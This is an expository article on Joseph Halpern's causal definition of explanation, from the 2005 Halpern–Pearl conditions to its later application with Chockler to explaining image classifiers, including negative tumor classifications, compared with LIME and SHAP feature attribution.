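# Joseph Halpern's causal theory of explanation and its use in explaining image classifiers

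## The 2005 definition: an explanation is a cause that the questioner does not yet know

A theory of explanation is an account of what makes an answer to a "why?" question an explanation. The best-known such theories in twentieth-century philosophy relied on logic or statistics. Carl Hempel held that a law of nature and some particular facts explain an event if together they imply it. Other philosophers required the explanation to make the event more probable. Such accounts have trouble distinguishing what explains from what is explained. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, yet anyone who knows the sun's position can deduce either length from the other.

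Joseph Halpern (1953–2026), who according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026) was a professor of computer science at Cornell University from 1996 until his death in February 2026, built an answer on causes instead. He did so with Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Roughly, Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, count a fact as an explanation if the person asking is not certain of it but it would, if true, be a cause of the thing to be explained. (The two-part article first appeared in a philosophy journal in 2005; 2008 is the date on its online text.)

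### Causal models and the two arsonists

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of the others. Background factors outside the model have no equations, and a context is one setting of those factors. Halpern and Pearl consider only models without feedback loops, so a context determines the value of every variable.

In their running example, two arsonists may each drop a lit match in a different part of a dry forest. The variable ML₁ is 1 if the first arsonist drops a match and 0 if not, ML₂ does the same for the second, and FB is 1 if the forest burns down. The context determines what each arsonist intends, so there are four contexts: neither acts, only the first, only the second, or both. In one version of the story, called the one-match forest here, either match is enough, so FB = 1 if ML₁ = 1 or ML₂ = 1. In the other, the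 two-match forest, a single fire dies down, so FB = 1 only if both arsonists drop their matches.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, ignoring its own equation, while leaving the other equations unchanged. In the context where both arsonists act, setting ML₁ to 0 still lets the one-match forest burn, but not the two-match forest. Interventions also give the causal direction needed in the flagpole example, because when FB is set to 0, both matches are still dropped.

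Halpern and Pearl define causes with a model that already contains causal equations. They argue that this is not circular because the equations express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, while the definition is for questions about a single event, such as whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000.

The traditional test for a cause, which goes back to David Hume, is that the effect would not have happened without it. This works in the two-match forest. In the one-match forest, with both matches dropped, it gives the odd result that neither match caused the fire, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Halpern and Pearl therefore relax the test. A fact is an actual cause of an outcome if changing the fact changes the outcome, possibly with other variables held at chosen values. With ML₂ held at 0, the one-match forest burns only if the first arsonist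 drops his match. So the first match is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

The chosen values can differ from the ones that actually occurred, but the choice needs a limit. Suppose fire A burns down a house just before fire B gets there. If fire A had never started, whether the house burned down would depend on fire B, but we would not say that B burned it down. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that, with the candidate cause left in place, the outcome still occurs when one makes all or only some of the imagined changes, even if one also returns variables along the causal path to their actual values. Fire B does not meet this requirement, at least in a model with a variable for whether it reached a standing house. If one removes fire A but keeps the fact that B never reached a standing house, the house does not burn down.

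### From cause to explanation

A question about causes takes all the relevant facts as given. Someone who asks for an explanation is missing some of them. Halpern and Pearl follow the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in making explanation relative to what the questioner knows, and they represent that knowledge by K, the set of contexts that the questioner considers possible. In the basic version the questioner knows the causal model and is unsure only of the context. A candidate, which is one fact or several joined by "and", explains an outcome relative to K under four conditions:

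- EX1: The outcome holds in every context in K. The questioner takes the fire as established and wants to know why it happened.
- EX2: The candidate is a "sufficient cause" of the outcome in every context in K where the candidate is true.
- EX3: The candidate is minimal, so that no part of it would satisfy EX2 by itself.
- EX4: The candidate is false in some context in K and true in another. The questioner neither knows it already nor has ruled it out.

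A "sufficient cause" here is a fact that passes the test for an actual cause, except that it may include irrelevant details, as in "the first arsonist dropped a match and sneezed". The term is weaker than it sounds, because the fact would not necessarily bring about the outcome in other contexts. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, rename it a "weak actual cause" because Halpern later stopped treating it as an adequate account of sufficiency.

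Suppose the one-match forest has burned and only the arsonists could have done it. K has three contexts: only the first arsonist dropped a match, only the second did, or both did. "The first arsonist dropped a match" is an explanation because it is true in two of these contexts, is a cause of the fire in both, and is false in the third. The same holds for "the second arsonist dropped a match". "Both dropped matches" is not an explanation, because either half is enough on its own.

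In the two-match forest, anyone who sees the fire can infer that both arsonists dropped matches, so K shrinks to a single context. Each match is a cause of the fire, but neither is an explanation, because an explanation must be true in one context in K and false in another. For the same reason, nothing counts as an explanation for someone who already knows everything relevant. Halpern and Pearl think this fits ordinary speech. A person who discovers a fact and says "Aha! That explains it" is speaking relative to what she knew just before the discovery.

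Suppose that lightning can also burn the two-match forest without help, and that K contains three contexts: the first arsonist's match with lightning, the second arsonist's match with lightning, and both matches without lightning. "The first arsonist dropped a match" now fails EX2. It is a cause of the fire where both matches fell, but not where lightning struck, because there the lone match would have gone out and the lightning caused the fire. Imagining that the second match also fell and that there was no lightning does not make the first match a cause in that context. The restriction on imagined changes rules this out, because if only the lightning is removed, there is no fire. "Both arsonists dropped matches" passes EX2, and so does "lightning struck". So a fact can be a cause of the fire in the actual context without explaining it to this questioner. Naming one arsonist, as Halpern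 and Pearl put it, "would only trigger a further quest for the identity of her accomplice".

None of the four conditions requires the explanation to be true. "The first arsonist did it" explains, relative to K, why the one-match forest burned, even if the second arsonist acted alone. Halpern and Pearl note that one can add the actual context to the definition and require the explanation to be true in that context, and that little else would change.

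What counts as an explanation also depends on how the outcome is worded. In a puzzle from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the forest catches fire in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. On the 2005 definition, the rain is a cause of the fire's being in June but not of there being a fire. An answer to "why was there a fire?" should therefore mention the storms, while an answer to "why in June?" can also mention the rain. Awkwardly, Halpern and Pearl still count the rain as a cause in a context where the only storm is in June, so that the fire would have come in June with or without the rain. Their reason is that the rain would have mattered if there had been a May storm. Halpern's revised definition of cause, which holds other variables only at their actual values, does not count the rain as a cause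 in that context.

McAreavey and Liu criticize the four conditions more strongly, but their examples do not quite test the 2005 theory. In one, the questioner knows that lightning started a fire and thinks that someone may also have dropped a match on spilled benzine. They find that the 2005 conditions give only cluttered explanations, such as "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match", but they combine those conditions with the revised definition of cause. Under the 2005 definition of cause, lightning satisfies EX2 by itself in every context, so the cluttered explanations violate minimality. Only the dropped match remains, which is also the only nontrivial explanation that McAreavey and Liu derive from Halpern's revised definition of explanation. In another example, they let K include contexts without a fire, so EX1 rules out every candidate.

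### Partial explanations and explanatory power

EX2 is strict, since a single context can rule out a candidate. Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with an example from Gärdenfors. Victoria is tanned, and someone asks why. The model has variables for whether she took a holiday in the Canary Islands, whether it was sunny there, and whether she went to a tanning salon, and K contains every combination that would leave her tanned. "She went to the Canary Islands" fails EX2, though most people would accept it, because in some contexts in K she went there, saw no sun, and got her tan at the salon. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" passes.

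To make room for the shorter answer, Halpern and Pearl give the questioner a probability distribution over the contexts in K. Discard from K the contexts where the candidate is true without being a sufficient cause, and call what remains K′. The candidate is then a partial explanation, and its goodness is the probability of K′ given that the candidate is true:

goodness = Pr(K′ | candidate)

If the questioner assigns a probability of 0.9 to the islands having been sunny, given that Victoria went there and is tanned, the holiday is a partial explanation of her tan, with goodness 0.9. A full explanation has goodness 1.

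Not every partial explanation extends to a full one. Suppose a television has sound but no picture. The only cause the owner knows of is a faulty picture tube, but the picture also sometimes disappears for unknown reasons. Explanations may mention only variables in the model, and the unknown reasons belong to the background, so the faulty tube remains a partial explanation. If the model gains a named variable for the unknown reasons, it yields a full explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this to the way people invoke gods to explain the otherwise inexplicable, and to the medical habit of naming a cluster of symptoms and then citing the name as an explanation. The comparison is a little unflattering to their own theory, since it implies that one can obtain explanations by adding names to the model.

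A partial explanation can also have high goodness and still not be worth giving. If the questioner knows that there was oxygen in the forest, EX4 excludes oxygen as an explanation of the fire. But if she allows for one very unlikely context in which some other gas fed the flames, oxygen becomes a partial explanation with very high goodness. Telling her about oxygen is still useless because it lacks explanatory power, which concerns how strongly a candidate would have led her to expect the outcome before she knew that the outcome had occurred.

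Gärdenfors had put this idea at the centre of his account, which Chajewska and Halpern (2013) describe in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, a 1997 conference paper that went online in 2013. On this account, people ask for explanations of things they know but did not expect. To test a candidate explanation, we remove the outcome from the questioner's beliefs, changing the rest as little as possible, and check whether learning the candidate would raise the outcome's probability. If David has the flu, "he was playing with Sara, who has the flu" passes this test. The candidate must also be something the questioner does not already know for certain.

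The trouble is that correlation can raise a probability as well as causation can. A falling barometer makes rain more likely, so it explains rain on this account, and with high power. Halpern and Pearl change the measure. They start from the questioner's probabilities before the observation, over a wider set of contexts that includes dry days, and ask how probable the contexts in K′ are, given the candidate:

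explanatory power = Pr⁻(K′ | candidate)

Here Pr⁻ is the earlier probability. Suppose rain follows four out of five falls of the barometer, so the probability of rain given a fall is 0.8. But the fall does not cause the rain in any context, since pushing the needle up would not stop the rain. K′ therefore contains no context in which the barometer falls, and the explanatory power is zero. For a full explanation, no contexts are discarded, and the measure equals the probability of the outcome given the candidate, as in Gärdenfors.

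Gärdenfors knew that a symptom can raise the probability of a disease without causing it, and he had a separate definition of causal explanation for such cases. Chajewska and Halpern grant that this definition solves that problem but find that others remain. If a coin toss has nothing to do with David's flu, "David has the flu and the coin landed heads" still counts as an explanation of David's flu, with the greatest possible power. EX3 excludes it because the coin contributes nothing to the explanation.

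### When the questioner is unsure how the world works

The discussion so far has assumed that the questioner knows the causal model, but often the questioner doesn't. Gärdenfors's example is a Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to hear about his job, while a friend who already knows about the job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer.

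In the general definition, K becomes a set of pairs, each made up of a causal model and a context. An explanation also becomes a pair, made up of a causal statement, which narrows down the models, and a fact, which must be a sufficient cause in every remaining case where it is true. Halpern and Pearl apply this to paresis, a late complication that only a small share of people with syphilis develop. The philosopher Michael Scriven had used paresis to argue against theories that require an explanation to make the outcome probable. A doctor who knows the causal model and sees paresis can infer the syphilis and needs no explanation. For someone who does not know the model, the explanation is a description of how paresis arises, together with the fact that the patient has syphilis. If the models themselves have probabilities, the causal part can be statistical, as in "with probability 0.9, working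 with asbestos causes lung cancer".

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from this framework but reject every condition except EX1. They treat an explanation as something a speaker tells a listener, and they measure its quality by how much it improves the listener's later decisions. In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires, and he wonders whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because the roof was thatched" can give him exactly the information he needs. They object that EX2 excludes this explanation because thatch plays no part in one of the models Bob considers.

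That objection holds against the basic definition but not the general one, which lets the answer include the statement that thatch causes fires. The obstacle is EX4, because even in the general definition it applies to the fact alone, and Bob already knows that the roof was thatched. Taken literally, EX4 would also rule out the explanation that Halpern and Pearl intend for Mr. Johansson's friend. The natural repair would be to require only that the questioner not already know both the fact and the accompanying statement.

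Two further examples seem less damaging. In the first, Bob arrives late, finds Charlie cross, and wonders if a forgotten birthday is also to blame. He already knows that his lateness was a cause, but "Because you were late" still tells him something, because he can infer from the silence about the birthday that it was not one. That inference is a matter of conversation more than of explanation. In the second, two roommates have each drunk Bob's milk, and Harding and colleagues think it better to name both, although naming one is enough under EX3. But Bob wants to know whom to confront, so he is asking who took his milk, which is a different question from why it is gone.

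Halpern (2025) later applied the revised form of this approach to mathematics in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*. Mathematical truths hold in every possible context, so a questioner would already know them all, and no mathematical fact could be new to them. To avoid this, Halpern lets the questioner consider "impossible" worlds, such as one where 4373 is not prime. The fact that 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 can then explain why it is the sum of two squares. For a typical questioner, the calculation 62² + 23² = 4373 alone is only a partial explanation.

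### Disjunctions and trade-offs

Halpern and Pearl admit that the definition does not allow explanations with "or" in them, although "either A or B did it, I don't know which" is a sensible thing to say. Suppose that two arsonists together, lightning or an unattended campfire could have burned the two-match forest. The disjunction of all three possibilities is true in every context in K, so EX4 excludes it, but the disjunction of any two satisfies EX4. It is strange to reject the list of all possible causes and accept the list of all but one. Halpern and Pearl also saw no reasonable way to restate minimality for disjunctions. They recommend building the disjunction into the model, with a single variable for "at least one arsonist dropped a match".

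Twenty years later, *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) restated the definition of cause so that it applies in any framework with a notion of "if this were so, that would be so", and extended it to explanation. The new definition allows disjunctive causes, but the modeller must now choose which statements may be held fixed while testing a candidate cause. If arbitrary disjunctions may be held fixed, every true statement is a cause of every other.

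The other gap is that Halpern and Pearl give each candidate a probability, a goodness and an explanatory power, but offer no rule for combining them when they rank candidates differently. Detailed explanations tend to have more power but a lower probability. Artificial intelligence research at the time mostly ranked explanations by probability alone, which favours answers like oxygen, while Gärdenfors ranked them by power without considering their probability.

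## The revised definition applied to image classifiers

Halpern later changed both his definition of cause and the definition of explanation built on it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gave a simpler definition of cause that also deals with problems Hopkins and Pearl had found in the earlier one. Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) gave a new definition of explanation. In *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), Halpern and Hana Chockler, a computer scientist at King's College London, applied both new definitions to programs that label images.

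### What Halpern changed

The 2005 test for a cause allowed holding other variables at values they don't actually have, within a rather complicated limit. The modified test doesn't need that limit because it allows holding other variables only at their actual values. Under the modified test, a fact, or several facts joined by "and", is an actual cause of an outcome in a context if it meets three conditions: (1) the fact and the outcome are both true in that context, (2) changing the fact while holding some (or no) other variables at their actual values would prevent the outcome, and (3) no part of the fact meets conditions 1 and 2 by itself.

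In the example of the house that burns down just before fire B arrives, fire A passes this test if one holds fixed the fact that fire B never reached a standing house. Fire B is not a cause, because treating it as one would require supposing that fire A missed the house, when in fact fire A reached it.

The revised definition gives a different result for the forest that needs only one match to burn. When both arsonists drop matches, the analysis must keep the second match as dropped, so the forest still burns if the first is removed. The actual cause is the two matches together, and each match is only part of a cause.

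The revised definition of explanation reuses the labels EX1 to EX3 for different requirements, so plain names are clearer here. A candidate explains an outcome relative to K, the set of contexts under consideration, if it meets four conditions:

- Necessity: In every context in K where the candidate and the outcome are both true, at least one of the candidate's facts is part of an actual cause of the outcome. The rest of that cause may lie outside the candidate.
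- Sufficiency: In every context in K, making the candidate true by intervention produces the outcome.
- Minimality: No part of the candidate meets the necessity and sufficiency conditions by itself.
- Possibility: The candidate and the outcome are both true in at least one context in K.

The main addition is sufficiency, which had no equivalent in the 2005 definition, even though that definition used the term "sufficient cause". K can now also contain contexts where the outcome does not occur, which the old EX1 ruled out.

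Halpern and Pass use an example to show why the necessity condition is still needed. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. K has three contexts: both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, both throw and Billy's arrives first, or only Suzy throws. "Suzy threw" is sufficient in all three, but it is not part of a cause when Billy's rock arrives first. The explanation is "Suzy and Billy both threw", because Suzy's throw satisfies necessity when both throw and her rock arrives first, and Billy's does when his arrives first.

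The 2024 paper leaves out the old condition EX4, that the questioner must not already know the explanation. Halpern and Pass, in their restatement of the book's definition, use the condition only to separate "nontrivial" explanations from trivial ones. If the questioner already knows that both children threw, "both threw" is still an explanation of the broken bottle, but a trivial one.

Chockler and Halpern do not say why they dropped the condition, but one can infer a good reason. Someone looking at a picture already sees every pixel. If K represented her knowledge, it would contain just that one image, and no set of pixels could be true in one context in K and false in another. EX4 would then reject every explanation made of pixels. She does not know how the classifier works, but that is a fact about the causal model, not the context. So although Chockler and Halpern keep the symbol K,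 it now stands for the images chosen to test a candidate explanation, no longer for what the user knows.

### From pixels to a causal model

Chockler and Halpern take their causal model from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal et al., 2021), which used it to evaluate feature-attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. Each pixel is a variable whose value is its colour and intensity, and the label is another variable, O. The context determines the pixel values, and the equation for O is the function the neural network computes from them. Every combination of pixel values has its own context, so K is in effect a set of images, and a probability over contexts is a probability of encountering different images. Chockler and Halpern assume that the network outputs a single label and that pixels do not affect one another, which they admit is generally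 false but which makes explanations much easier to extract.

Few sets of pixels will meet the necessity and sufficiency conditions in every image, so partial explanations matter more here than in the forest. Their goodness is now a pair of numbers (α, β), one for necessity and one for sufficiency:

α = Pr(part of the candidate belongs to an actual cause of the label | the candidate and the label are both true)

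β = Pr(making the candidate true produces the label)

Both probabilities are over the images in K. Chockler and Halpern treat α and β as lower bounds, and the values given here are the highest possible. α is close to the 2005 theory's single goodness number, and β is new. If the candidate is a small picture of a cat's head, β is the share of images that the classifier would label "cat" after someone pasted the head onto them. A head that fills most of the frame will usually have a higher β than a tiny one.

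For example, suppose a classifier for three-pixel images outputs "cat" if pixel 1 is on and at least one of pixels 2 and 3 is on, and all eight images are equally likely. (Mothilal and colleagues use the same rule, written as a weighted sum.) The candidate explanation is "pixel 1 is on". Switching pixel 1 on produces "cat" unless pixels 2 and 3 are both off, so β is 3/4. In all three images labeled "cat", switching pixel 1 off would remove the label, so α is 1. The explanation's goodness is therefore (1, 3/4).

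"Pixels 1 and 2 are on" has goodness (1, 1), so it is a full explanation. It is minimal because pixel 1 alone has a sufficiency of only 3/4 and pixel 2 alone only 1/2. By symmetry, "pixels 1 and 3 are on" is also a full explanation. If the classifier stays the same but K contains only the four images where pixel 2 is on, pixel 1 alone is sufficient in all of them and becomes a full explanation.

A high α can be easy to get. The definition of cause requires only that some alternative would have prevented the outcome, however unlikely that alternative was. Halpern and Pass give the example of Bob, who runs away from a ticking bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. Running away counts as a cause of the explosion even if Bob did not know the code. Similarly, a group of pixels counts as a cause of a label if some other setting of those pixels would change the label, even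 if that setting is a pattern of noise that no camera would record.

### When sufficiency is enough

Explaining an image classifier's output does not always require a search for causes. Theorem 1 of Chockler and Halpern's paper assumes that the pixels do not affect one another, that every combination of pixel values is a possible image, that the label depends only on the pixels, and that some change to the pixels would change the label. Under these assumptions, a candidate explanation that is true, minimal and sufficient in every possible image also satisfies the necessity condition.

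The proof starts with an image where the candidate is true and a smallest set of pixels whose alteration would change the label. That set must include a pixel from the candidate, because otherwise the altered image would still contain the whole candidate and, by sufficiency, keep its label. The set is also an actual cause, because altering it changes the label and altering only part of it does not. So at least one pixel in the candidate is part of an actual cause.

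The independence assumption matters because a pixel that depends on another can be sufficient for the label without being part of any cause. Suppose that pixel A copies pixel B, and that the label appears if either is on. Switching B off also switches A off, so B is a cause by itself, and A is not part of any cause even though it is sufficient for the label.

Chockler and Halpern add that, when the assumptions hold, one can drop the necessity condition from the definition of explanation. This is correct if K contains every image but not for every smaller K, because the altered image in the proof may fall outside K, where the sufficiency condition does not apply. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" if pixel 3 is on, or if pixel 1 is on and pixel 2 is off. Let K contain only the image with all three pixels off and the image with all three on. Setting pixel 1 to on produces "cat" in both, and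 without that change the first image is not labeled "cat", so "pixel 1 is on" is sufficient and minimal. But in the image with all three on, pixel 3 is the only cause of the label, because switching it off removes the label and the other two pixels make no difference while it is on.

The theorem has no counterpart for partial explanations either, since necessity and sufficiency can hold in different images. Chockler and Halpern construct an example, given here with five pixels. The classifier outputs 0 if an even number (possibly zero) of the last four pixels are off, unless all five are on. Suppose that 90% of images have an even number off among the last four, with each such arrangement equally likely, and that the first pixel is independent of the rest. "The first pixel is off" then has a β of 0.9, almost entirely because the label is so common. But the first pixel matters in only one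 of the eight such arrangements, so α is 1/8.

### The dispute with Mothilal and colleagues

Mothilal and colleagues cite Halpern for their definition of explanation, but Chockler and Halpern find that it differs from Halpern's in three ways. Mothilal and colleagues always include every possible image in K. When testing for a cause, they do not require other variables to keep their actual values. For necessity, they require the candidate or some part of it to be a complete actual cause in each relevant context, whereas Halpern allows facts outside the candidate to complete the cause.

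Chockler and Halpern illustrate the last difference with an election. Three voters, A, B and C, each independently vote for a politician or abstain, and one vote is enough to elect her. Under Halpern's definition, "A voted for her" explains her victory because A's vote is sufficient in every context and, in every context where A voted, it is part of the actual cause, which is all the votes cast. The same is true of B's vote and C's.

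Under the altered definition, A's vote does not qualify as an explanation, because in the context where A and C both voted for her, changing A's vote alone would not change the result. Two votes do not qualify either, because in the context where all three voted for her, the third vote would still elect her. Only "A, B and C all voted for her" qualifies, which is odd because one vote is enough to win.

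That result depends on which notion of cause the altered definition uses. The first notion that Mothilal and colleagues state allows imagined values for the other variables. If we imagine that B and C abstained, A's vote is decisive, so a single vote is an explanation after all. Chockler and Halpern call the failure to rule out imagined values an apparent oversight. But Mothilal and colleagues may have meant to use an early Halpern–Pearl definition that allowed them, since they label their version the "original definition", which is also that early definition's name.

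The criticism does apply to their stricter version, which holds nothing else fixed and tests whether changing the candidate alone would change the outcome. They use this version to connect the theory to counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would change the output. In the three-pixel classifier, "pixel 2 is on" has an α of 1 under Halpern's definition but only 1/2 under the stricter version, because when all three pixels are on, switching off pixel 2 alone does not remove the label. Chockler and Halpern also prove that anything that meets the stricter necessity test and the conditions on sufficiency and minimality is a partial explanation in Halpern's sense, so the stricter test leaves out good explanations without letting in bad ones.

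Images usually have several explanations, so the difference matters in practice. A classifier might label a picture "cat" based on the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Each of these groups is an explanation under Halpern's definition, but under the altered definition only the three groups combined are.

Chockler and Halpern say that the output of existing tools, typically one such group, matches Halpern's definition when K contains the original image and all partial coverings of it. This seems too generous to the tools, because with that K the definition would require the label to stay the same however much of the rest of the image is visible. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) reports a case where that fails. The classifier labeled a full picture "ladybug" and gave the same label when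 all but a small set of its pixels were masked, but uncovering no more than 20 further pixels changed the label to a young newt.

### Explaining why there is no tumor

A doctor may want to know why a classifier output "no tumor" for a brain scan. Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition needs no change for this case. For sufficiency, setting the pixels chosen as the explanation to their values in the scan should produce "no tumor" with high probability. For necessity, altering some minimal set of pixels that includes at least one of the chosen ones should change the output to "tumor".

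Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumor in their lifetime, so in scans from the general population almost any single harmless-looking pixel has a β close to 1. Its α can be high too, because changing that pixel along with enough others would typically produce "tumor". When both are high, the pixel counts as an excellent explanation, even though one dark pixel is no reason to think that a brain is healthy.

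Chockler and Halpern respond that the probabilities should come from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumor, and that α and β should both be very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumor sites, with values that make a tumor there very unlikely.

They compare this with how a radiologist might defend a negative finding to a colleague, by pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why each is harmless. To shorten such an explanation, they suggest lowering β, so that the explanation covers only the smallest set of regions with enough total probability. Another option is to restrict K to images where all the unsuspicious regions are blank.

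Each suggestion has a drawback. If the classifier labels 70% of suspected patients' scans "no tumor", a single harmless pixel has a β of about 0.7. So β can be lowered only if it stays above the base rate, or single pixels will count as explanations again. Restricting K avoids this but requires someone to decide beforehand which regions are suspicious. It also removes the guarantee of Theorem 1, so one has to check necessity separately.

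A simpler explanation of why a scan shows no tumor uses a known minimum size for tumors. Tumors look light on these scans, so a grid of small dark patches, spaced too closely for the smallest tumor to fit between them, rules out a tumor anywhere in the scan. This method depends heavily on the subject, and it would not explain why a picture contains no cat, because cats come in many colors. Chockler and Halpern note, however, that in a seascape one could at least ignore the sea.

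The grid also relies on the classifier behaving sensibly. Sufficiency depends on the classifier's output, not on whether the patient has a tumor, and a network might output "tumor" even when the dark grid leaves no room for one. Chockler and Halpern partly allow for this by basing the spacing on the smallest tumor the model recognizes, but someone would still have to test that.

### Tools for explaining absence

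In 2024 Chockler and Halpern wrote that no existing tool could explain why a classifier finds something absent from an image. The tools they had in mind rank an image's pixels by importance and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones. A brain tumor can appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious way to rank the pixels for "no tumor".

*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) presented two methods that produce heat maps for scans in which a model detects no nodule. The maps highlight the corners and borders of the scan, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model is not focusing on anything inside. This may be useful to know, but the causal definition requires pixels whose values rule out a nodule, and the maps do not identify any.

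In *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) present nito, a tool for explaining negative classifications, and test it on several medical datasets. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. nito computes an explanation template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, then projects it onto each new scan, so it doesn't have to rank the pixels of a healthy image. Much of the explanation is therefore the same for every patient, unlike a radiologist's account of the suspicious regions in a particular brain. Kelly, Chockler and Blake also discuss differences between the theory and what nito does.

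A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues took another approach in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026). They argue that explanations based on masking are "less insightful" for negative results, because masking serves to locate a tumor and the classifier has found none. They instead look for a small change to the scan that would change its label from "no tumor" to "tumor". Their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumor" and takes the pixels that explain that label. It then shifts the values in a small rectangle of the negative scan, step by step, towards the values of those pixels. If the label does not change, it tries a larger rectangle.

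The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions, all with negative labels. The better of two variants changed the label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images while keeping the new image close to the original, though the limits on closeness differed between the two datasets. Two rival methods based on generative models also changed many labels, but they altered the images much more. In one brain scan the classifier had missed a real tumor, and the method shows how small a change would have made it output "tumor". Whether clinicians find such images useful is still untested.

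Under the 2024 definition, these images address only necessity. They show that certain pixels would have to differ for the label to be "tumor", but they do not show which pixels are enough to guarantee "no tumor".

Altered images may also leave it unclear what the classifier was responding to. *What is Missing?* (2026), a study of neurons that respond to the absence of a concept, tests an older method that swaps patches between images until the label changes. In a toy model, the method correctly picks out a green patch as decisive but does not show whether the model relies on the patch's presence in one class, its absence in the other, or both. An altered brain scan raises the same doubt, because the change may have added something that looks like a tumor or removed something the classifier treats as a sign of health.

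## Feature attribution and other rival accounts of explanation

In the causal definition, an explanation is a set of facts. The most widely used tools for explaining machine-learning models instead give each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. The best known are LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

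### How LIME and SHAP score features

LIME imitates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. For an image, it divides the picture into segments, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The weight of each segment in the linear model is its score. As Mothilal and colleagues write it, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

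L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, L measures how badly g matches f in the neighborhood πₓ of the input x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity.

SHAP borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP the features are the team, and v(S) is the output one would expect from knowing only the features in the set S. The calculation starts with no features, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much the expected output changes when feature i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

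φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is how much adding i to S changes v. An exact calculation requires v for all 2ⁿ sets, so SHAP usually estimates the result.

The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the features outside S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two main options. One fills them in without regard to the known features, as if someone had set the known ones by hand. The other uses values that tend to occur with the known ones. The two options give the same result only if the features are independent. If a loan model doesn't use postcodes but postcodes are correlated with income, the second option can give the postcode a nonzero score.

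Grad-CAM, another common method for images, uses a network's hidden layers to make a heat map of the regions that matter for a label.

### The case for scores

Scores have advantages over a list of facts, most clearly when the output is a number. Suppose a model prices a standard house at $200,000. With a garden the price is $230,000, on a busy road it is $180,000, and with both it is $190,000, because a garden beside a busy road is worth less. The garden adds $30,000 if it is added first and $10,000 if it is added after the road, so its Shapley value is the average, $20,000. The road's is −$30,000. The two values sum to −$10,000, which is the full difference in price between the house with both features and the standard one.

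To apply Halpern's definition, one must first turn the price into a statement that is true or false. If the statement is "the price is below $200,000", the busy road is the only explanation. If it is "the price is exactly $190,000", the explanation is the garden and the road together. Neither explanation shows that the garden raises the price, or by how much.

Shapley values also rest on explicit axioms. *TopoSHAP* (2026) lists four: the scores add up to the total change in output (efficiency); features that make the same difference in every combination get the same score (symmetry); a feature that never makes a difference gets zero (null player); and adding two games together adds their scores (linearity). No other way of assigning scores satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee used a different set of axioms and thought symmetry redundant, but van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs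 for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the axioms govern only how to combine the values v(S), not how to choose v, and that no way of combining the values can correct a poor choice. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. For the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, SHAP gives x₁ a score of 1.0 and x₂ a score of 0.0 when it fills in missing features with their median values. When it uses the training data instead, the scores are 0.69 and 0.28. Yet lowering x₂ to 0.49 changes the output, so a score of zero does not mean that x₂ is irrelevant to the decision.

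### Two pixels with the same scores

Suppose an image has two pixels, both on, and the baseline for comparison has both off. One rule assigns the label if either pixel is on, and another assigns it only if both are on.

Under the either-pixel rule, whichever pixel comes first produces the label and the other adds nothing. Each pixel comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Under the both-pixels rule, the first pixel adds nothing and the second produces the label, so each again has a value of 1/2. Halpern's definition, with K containing all four possible images, distinguishes the two rules.

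| Rule | Shapley values | Explanations under Halpern's definition | Smallest change that removes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either pixel is enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | "Pixel 1 is on"; "pixel 2 is on" | Switch off both pixels |
| Both pixels are needed | 1/2 and 1/2 | "Pixels 1 and 2 are on" | Switch off either pixel |

The scores correctly show that the pixels matter equally and together account for the label, but not whether one pixel is a backup for the other or useless without it. Any formula that satisfies efficiency and symmetry would give the same scores, because the pixels play identical roles and the total is 1. LIME's weights are also 1/2 under both rules if all four images count equally.

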